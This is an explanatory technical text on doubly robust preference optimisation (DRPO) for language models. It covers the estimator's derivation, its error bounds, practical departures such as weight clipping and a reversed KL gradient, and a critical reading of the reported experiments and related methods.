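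Fine-tuning on both responses in every pair removes this bias, because the winners and losers together follow μ. The resulting model is a better estimate of the source but may be a worse anchor, since it also imitates the bad responses. Reweighting old comparisons requires the estimate of the source, and small errors in the estimated token probabilities multiply over a long response. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the source's exact probabilities for every record, which restricts their method to datasets whose source model is known and available.

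## Doubly robust preference optimisation

Reweighting old comparisons requires knowing which policy generated the responses, and relying on a fitted preference model requires that model to be correct. Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches in doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) so that, given enough data, an error in one component does not bias the estimate if the other is correct. This guarantee applies to the estimator they analyse, but their training algorithm also caps some of the estimator's weights, which removes much of the protection against a wrong preference model.

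### The idea from causal inference

Doubly robust estimation comes from research on missing data and causal inference. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to a random 20 of 100 similar patients, and 14 of the 20 recover. A researcher wants to know what share of all 100 would have recovered with the drug, and has a model that predicts 60%.

The researcher could report the model's 60% or reweight the treated patients instead. Each had a 20% chance of treatment and so stands for five patients, which gives 14 × 5 = 70 recoveries out of 100. But if the hospital's records wrongly put the chance of treatment at 25%, each treated patient stands for only four, and the estimate falls to 56%.

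A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the treated patients' outcomes. The model predicted 12 recoveries among the 20, two fewer than there were. With the correct weight of five, the two missed recoveries raise the estimate by 10 percentage points, to 70%. With the wrong weight of four, they raise it by 8 points, to 68%. If the model had predicted 70%, there would have been nothing to correct, and the wrong weight would have had no effect.

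When both components are wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors. If the model is off by 10 points and the weight by 20%, the estimate is off by 2 points. Subtracting the same estimate for untreated patients gives the estimated effect of the drug.

Preference data have the same gap. People compared responses from the sampling policy μ, but the developer wants to know how people would have judged responses from a new policy π. The fitted preference model ĝ corresponds to the recovery model, and an estimate μ̂ of the sampling policy to the treatment probability.

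### Building the estimator

The goal is to estimate p\*(π), the total preference of π over μ. The direct method generates responses from π, uses ĝ to predict how often each would beat the recorded responses to the same prompt, and averages the predictions. This requires ĝ to be correct, but it doesn't require μ's probabilities, because the recorded responses are already draws from μ.

Importance sampling uses people's recorded choices instead. Write ŵ(y) for π(y)/μ̂(y), the ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the source's supposed probability. Each record contributes

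$$\tfrac12\Big[\hat w(Y^{(1)})\,Z+\hat w(Y^{(2)})\,(1-Z)\Big],$$

where Z is 1 if the person chose the first response. Suppose π is three times as likely as the source to give the first response and half as likely to give the second. The record then contributes 1.5 if the person chose the first and 0.25 if they chose the second. These contributions aren't probabilities, but their average approaches p\*(π) if the ratios are right.

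The doubly robust estimator adds a reweighted correction to the direct method:

$$\hat p(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{records}}\Big\{\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y^{(a)})\big]+\tfrac12\big[\hat w(Y^{(1)})-\hat w(Y^{(2)})\big]\big[Z-\hat g(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\big]\Big\}.$$

The last bracket is the residual, the recorded choice minus the predicted probability. In the example, suppose ĝ predicts that 70% of people choose the first response. The correction is then 0.375 when a person chooses it and −0.875 when they don't. These corrections average to zero if the true figure is 70% and to 0.125 if it is 80%. In the second case the estimate rises, because π favours a response that people like more than ĝ predicts.

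### Why the errors multiply

Write w for the correct ratio π/μ. If ĝ gives complementary answers when someone swaps the two responses, the two halves of the correction have the same average. With unlimited data, the estimator converges to

$$\mathbb E\big[w(y)\,\hat g(y,y')\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat w(y)\,\big(g^*(y,y')-\hat g(y,y')\big)\big],$$

where y and y′ are independent draws from μ. The target p\*(π) is the average of w(y) g\*(y, y′), and subtracting it leaves the bias:

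$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat w(y)-w(y)\big)\,\big(g^*(y,y')-\hat g(y,y')\big)\Big].$$

If either factor is zero everywhere, so is the bias.

The A, B, C example from earlier sections illustrates this numerically. In it, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. Suppose the source gave the three responses equally often, but the developer believes the probabilities were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The developer also uses a Bradley–Terry model fitted to other data, in which C was rare. The table shows the estimated total preference of a policy that always gives the same response.

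| Answer | True value | Direct method, wrong ĝ | Importance sampling, wrong μ̂ | Doubly robust, wrong ĝ only | Doubly robust, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The direct method and importance sampling both rank A first, but the doubly robust estimator correctly ranks B first, even though its preference model and importance ratio are both wrong. For A and B, the preference model is off by about 4.5 points and the ratio by a third, so the estimator's bias is their product, about 1.5 points.

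The preference model in this example comes from other data so that the correction has an effect. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same records by maximum likelihood matches every response's win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. With unlimited data, its direct-method estimate of total preference is therefore already correct, and the correction averages zero whatever μ̂ is. The correction matters when the reward model is too restricted, underfitted or trained on other comparisons.

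The requirement for complementary answers matters when the preference model is a language model that reads both responses together. If it adds 10 points to whichever response comes first, the estimate is 10 points too high, even with an exact μ̂ and unlimited data. Xu and colleagues' training algorithm avoids this by including each record in both orders and reweighting only the first response each time.

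### What the theorems guarantee

The error of an estimate has a random part, which shrinks with more data, and a bias, which may not. Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their estimator is

$$\text{SEB}+O\!\left(\frac{e_g}{n}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{e_{\mathrm{ref}}}{n}\right)+O\!\left(e_g^2\,e_{\mathrm{ref}}^2\right).$$

Here e_g is the root-mean-square error of ĝ, and e_ref is the root-mean-square difference between the ratio μ̂/μ and 1. SEB is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest error that any estimator in a broad class can achieve when neither component is known in advance. The SEB is proportional to 1/n, so the first three terms vanish as the data grow. The last term vanishes if either component is correct.

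With e_g = 0.1 and e_ref = 0.2, the last term is 0.0004, ignoring constants. At 2,500 records, 1/n is also 0.0004, so collecting many more records would bring little improvement. When both components improve with more data, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, that means errors of about 0.1 each, rather than the 0.01 that a 1/√n rate would give.

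For training, DRPO maximises the estimated total preference minus β times the KL divergence from μ̂, which therefore also serves as the anchor. Without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, Xu and colleagues prove that the trained policy's total preference falls short of the best in its class by at most

$$O\!\left(\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+e_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e_g\right),$$

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. If either component is correct and β tends to zero as n grows, the shortfall vanishes.

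When the Bradley–Terry model holds, a similar bound applies to expected reward, with the reward model's error in place of e_g. The corresponding bounds for PPO and DPO each contain a single component's error rather than a product of two. If both errors are 0.1, DRPO's term is 0.01 before constants, compared with 0.1 for PPO and DPO. These are only upper bounds, however, and DPO's can be much too pessimistic at small β (see the section on the KL penalty).

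The coverage assumption limits both π/μ and π/μ̂ to 1/ε. The bound on the bias is proportional to 1/ε, so if 1/ε is 10, errors of 10% and 20% guarantee only that the bias is within about 20 points instead of 2. The result on expected reward requires bounded rewards and a policy class that contains the ideal policy. Its proof converts a loss of total preference into a loss of reward by dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. If rewards range over 4 units, the slope can be as low as 0.018, so the loss of reward can be up to 57 times the loss of total preference.

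The theorems also assume that ĝ and μ̂ are fitted on data independent of the records used in the estimate. If ĝ has memorised the recorded choices, every residual is zero and the correction disappears, however badly ĝ predicts new comparisons. A developer can prevent this by fitting ĝ and μ̂ on one half of the data, computing the corrections on the other half, then swapping the halves.

### Two wrong models can be worse than one

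Kang and Schafer (2007) gave the classic warning about doubly robust estimators in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. They simulated estimating a population average from incomplete data when both models were slightly wrong. The doubly robust estimators did no better than the outcome model alone, and some did far worse when the estimated probabilities were close to zero.

For a policy that always gives one response, the bias formula shows exactly when this happens. Write w_err for the error in that response's predicted win rate. The direct method is off by w_err, and the doubly robust estimate is off by

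$$\Big(1-\frac{\mu(y)}{\hat\mu(y)}\Big)\,w_{\mathrm{err}}.$$

The correction makes the estimate worse if μ̂ gives the response less than half its true probability. In the A, B, C example, if the developer believes that the source gave A only 5% of the time, the ratio is 6.7 times too large. The estimate for A then drops to 0.31, which is much further from the true value of 0.57 than the direct method's 0.61.

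An error of this size is easy to make with long responses. If μ̂ understates each token's probability by 0.7%, it understates the probability of a 100-token response by a factor of two. DRPO tolerates a wrong reference policy only if the preference model is accurate, so μ̂ should still be chosen carefully.

### From the estimator to a training algorithm

The algorithm generates responses to each prompt from the current policy, three for the summarisation data and two for the dialogue data. It raises the probability of those that ĝ predicts will beat the recorded responses. It also adjusts the probabilities of the recorded responses according to the residuals. The adjustment is large if a person chose a response that ĝ predicted would lose.

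The ratios would make this unstable, so Xu and colleagues keep each one between 0.04 and 2.5. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token response 1% more likely than μ̂ does, the ratio is 2.7, which is above the cap. The algorithm still uses records whose ratio exceeds the cap, but gives them a weight of 2.5.

Clipping preserves DRPO's guarantee when μ̂ is wrong, but not when ĝ is wrong. If ĝ is correct, the residuals average to zero for every pair, so the average correction is zero whatever the weights. If ĝ is wrong and μ̂ is correct, removing ĝ's error requires the true ratios, which clipping changes. Suppose the source gives 1,000 responses equally often and the policy always gives one of them. The true ratio is 1,000, so with a cap of 2.5 the correction removes only 0.25% of the error. The cap does less damage early in training, because the ratios start at 1 when the policy starts as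 a copy of μ̂.

The KL penalty also changes in practice. For each generated response, the algorithm computes z = μ̂(y)/π(y) and adds β(z − 1 − log z) to the loss. Averaged over the policy's responses, this equals β times the intended KL(π ‖ μ̂). But the algorithm differentiates the loss with the generated responses held fixed, which gives an average gradient of

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\sum_y\hat\mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

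This is the gradient of the reversed divergence, which hardly penalises a policy for overproducing rare responses. Raising a response's probability from one in ten billion to 0.1 makes the intended divergence about 2 but the reversed one only about 0.1. The reversed divergence is also infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response the anchor can produce, so the proof's bound on the penalty no longer applies as written.

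The penalty is also twice as strong as the stated β of 0.04 implies. The printed algorithm includes each record in both orders and then halves the preference terms but not the penalty, so β acts like 0.08 in the original objective.

A wrong anchor does more harm when β is larger. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the wrong anchor gave the best response a probability of 0.1. With a correct preference model and exact optimisation of the original objective, that anchor lowers the expected reward from 0.994 to 0.982 at β = 0.04, and from 0.917 to 0.758 at β = 0.08. Double robustness does not prevent this loss, because it comes from the penalty and not from the estimate of total preference. In the theorem, the loss vanishes because β tends to zero.

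### Testing the estimator on film reviews

Xu and colleagues first tested whether the estimator could measure the total preference of a policy they had already trained. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model, on 25,000 IMDb film reviews and used it to complete reviews from their first five words. They drew preference labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by a sentiment classifier's rewards, then trained a policy on those labels with DPO. Using 25,000 new prompts, they calculated that the policy's responses would be preferred to the fine-tuned model's with probability 0.681.

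The experiment tested the estimator with each combination of right and wrong components, averaging the results over 500 simulations. The wrong preference model assigned each pair a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. The mean squared error followed the pattern that the theorem predicts. With both components wrong, it was by far the largest and barely improved beyond 800 records. With either one right, it fell substantially as the number of records grew, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 records.

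The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model are less tidy. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Components | 500 records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

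When only the reference policy is wrong, the error falls about eightfold as the data grow sixfold, which is consistent with the theorem. When only the preference model is wrong, the error nearly stops falling. The errors in that row closely fit 0.015 + 5/n, and the constant term corresponds to a lasting bias of about 12 percentage points, which should be zero according to the theorem.

Clipping probably causes this bias. When the reference policy was correct, the researchers capped the ratios at 100, far above the 2.5 they used in training. A random preference model averages one half, so the correction has to supply the whole difference between one half and the true value. If the cap reduces the largest ratios, it removes part of that correction. The bias doesn't appear when the preference model is correct, as expected if clipping is the cause.

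The table also shows that the correction can increase error when it isn't needed. With the exact preference function, the direct method alone averages independent values between 0 and 1, so its mean squared error at 3,000 records is at most 0.25/3,000, or about 0.00008. Adding a correction based on the wrong reference policy raises the error to 0.0084, roughly 100 times that bound. A developer who trusts the preference model but doubts the estimated reference policy may therefore do better without the correction.

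### Summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues next trained policies on two tasks. For summarisation, they used the TL;DR data and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. DRPO-BT used PPO's reward model to predict preferences, and DRPO-GPM used a vector preference model of the kind Zhang and colleagues introduced. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

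On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO beat DPO and PPO by large margins, and they stayed ahead when sampling was less random. On HH, DRPO-GPM did best, while DRPO-BT beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and performed about as well as DPO.

The researchers attribute these results to robustness, but they didn't measure the errors that DRPO is supposed to tolerate. On TL;DR, they consider the reference policy probably wrong because it was trained on a similar but different dataset. On HH, they treat PPO's weak performance as a sign that the reward model may be wrong. Unstable training could also explain it, since their PPO runs on HH were very sensitive to the choice of reward model.

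DRPO may have outperformed DPO simply because it generates new responses from the current policy throughout training and scores them with a separate model, whereas DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. The comparison between DRPO-BT and PPO is more informative, because both generate new responses and use the same reward model.

PPO and DRPO-BT also differ in their objectives, independently of the correction. PPO maximises the score, so a response that scores 10 points above its opponent is worth 5 more than one that scores 5 points above. DRPO-BT converts scores into probabilities, so going from 5 to 10 points above raises the predicted win rate by only 0.7 percentage points. It therefore gains much less from extreme scores, which caused PPO's collapse on HH. Running DRPO-BT without the residual term would separate the benefit of double robustness from the benefits of new responses and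 bounded scores.

Tuning also differed between the methods. The researchers tried several KL weights for PPO and, on HH, several learning rates. They say they tuned DRPO less than the baselines, but they ran DPO and its variants, including IPO, with the default settings of a standard software library. In one set of comparisons, IPO lost to DRPO 98.5% of the time. The two methods maximise the same objective when data are unlimited, so a gap this large suggests that IPO's training went badly. In earlier experiments with online IPO and DPO, the best KL weights for the two methods differed by a factor of five, so defaults that suit DPO may not suit IPO.

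The judge's instructions may also have influenced the TL;DR results. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea, which favours any method that produces short summaries.

The researchers also tested the HH-trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has more general instructions. This benchmark normally compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, but all the trained policies had low win rates against that model, so the researchers used answers from their own supervised model instead. The resulting win rates measure improvement over this starting point and aren't comparable with the AlpacaEval results in earlier sections.

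The HH experiments also departed from the theorem's independence assumption. The researchers fitted the reference policy and the preference models to the same dataset they used for DRPO, and they do not describe splitting it. They did stop training the reward model after one pass through the data, which limits how much it can memorise.

### The target still depends on the source

Double robustness protects the estimate of total preference but doesn't change what total preference measures. With exact components, unlimited data and a negligible penalty, DRPO selects the same response as IPO, so in the A, B, C example its selection also changes from B to A when C becomes rare in the source.

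This dependence comes from the choice of goal, not from a mistaken μ̂. The estimate uses the recorded responses as the opponents, so DRPO's target is the total preference against the true source even if the developer doesn't know what that source was.

Xu and colleagues suggest extending the estimator to comparisons between any two policies, which would make it usable for Nash methods. The correction for a policy π against an opponent π′ would need the product of two ratios,

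$$\frac{\pi(Y^{(1)})}{\hat\mu(Y^{(1)})}\cdot\frac{\pi'(Y^{(2)})}{\hat\mu(Y^{(2)})}.$$

If both ratios are 10, their product is 100, so a few records could dominate the estimate. The opponent would also no longer be the source, so the direct method would have to generate responses for both sides. The developer would need either reliable weights for pairs of long texts or a preference model that is accurate well outside the data.

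### Related uses of the same idea

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applied doubly robust estimation to language models before DRPO. Its data are single texts, each with a numerical outcome such as a reader's rating, rather than pairs with a choice. The basic method weights each outcome by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the source distribution. A doubly robust version adds a model that predicts the outcome from the text. Because a numerical rating shows how strongly a reader responded, this approach can optimise the average outcome directly, whereas DRPO optimises how often a policy wins.

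*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the DRPO paper, describes a method that uses a second preference model to reduce noise. Suppose the recorded pairs happen to include more easy comparisons than their source usually produces. A developer who can sample from the source can adjust the training loss using the difference between the second model's predictions on the recorded pairs and its predictions on newly generated ones.

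When the source is known, the adjustment averages to zero, so it leaves the target unchanged even if the second model is wrong. It reduces estimation error when that model predicts people's choices well. It doesn't correct errors caused by the Bradley–Terry assumption, because with unlimited data the adjusted loss gives the same fitted reward as the original. DRPO uses its residuals to remove bias as well as noise, so it depends heavily on the ratios that its training algorithm has to clip.
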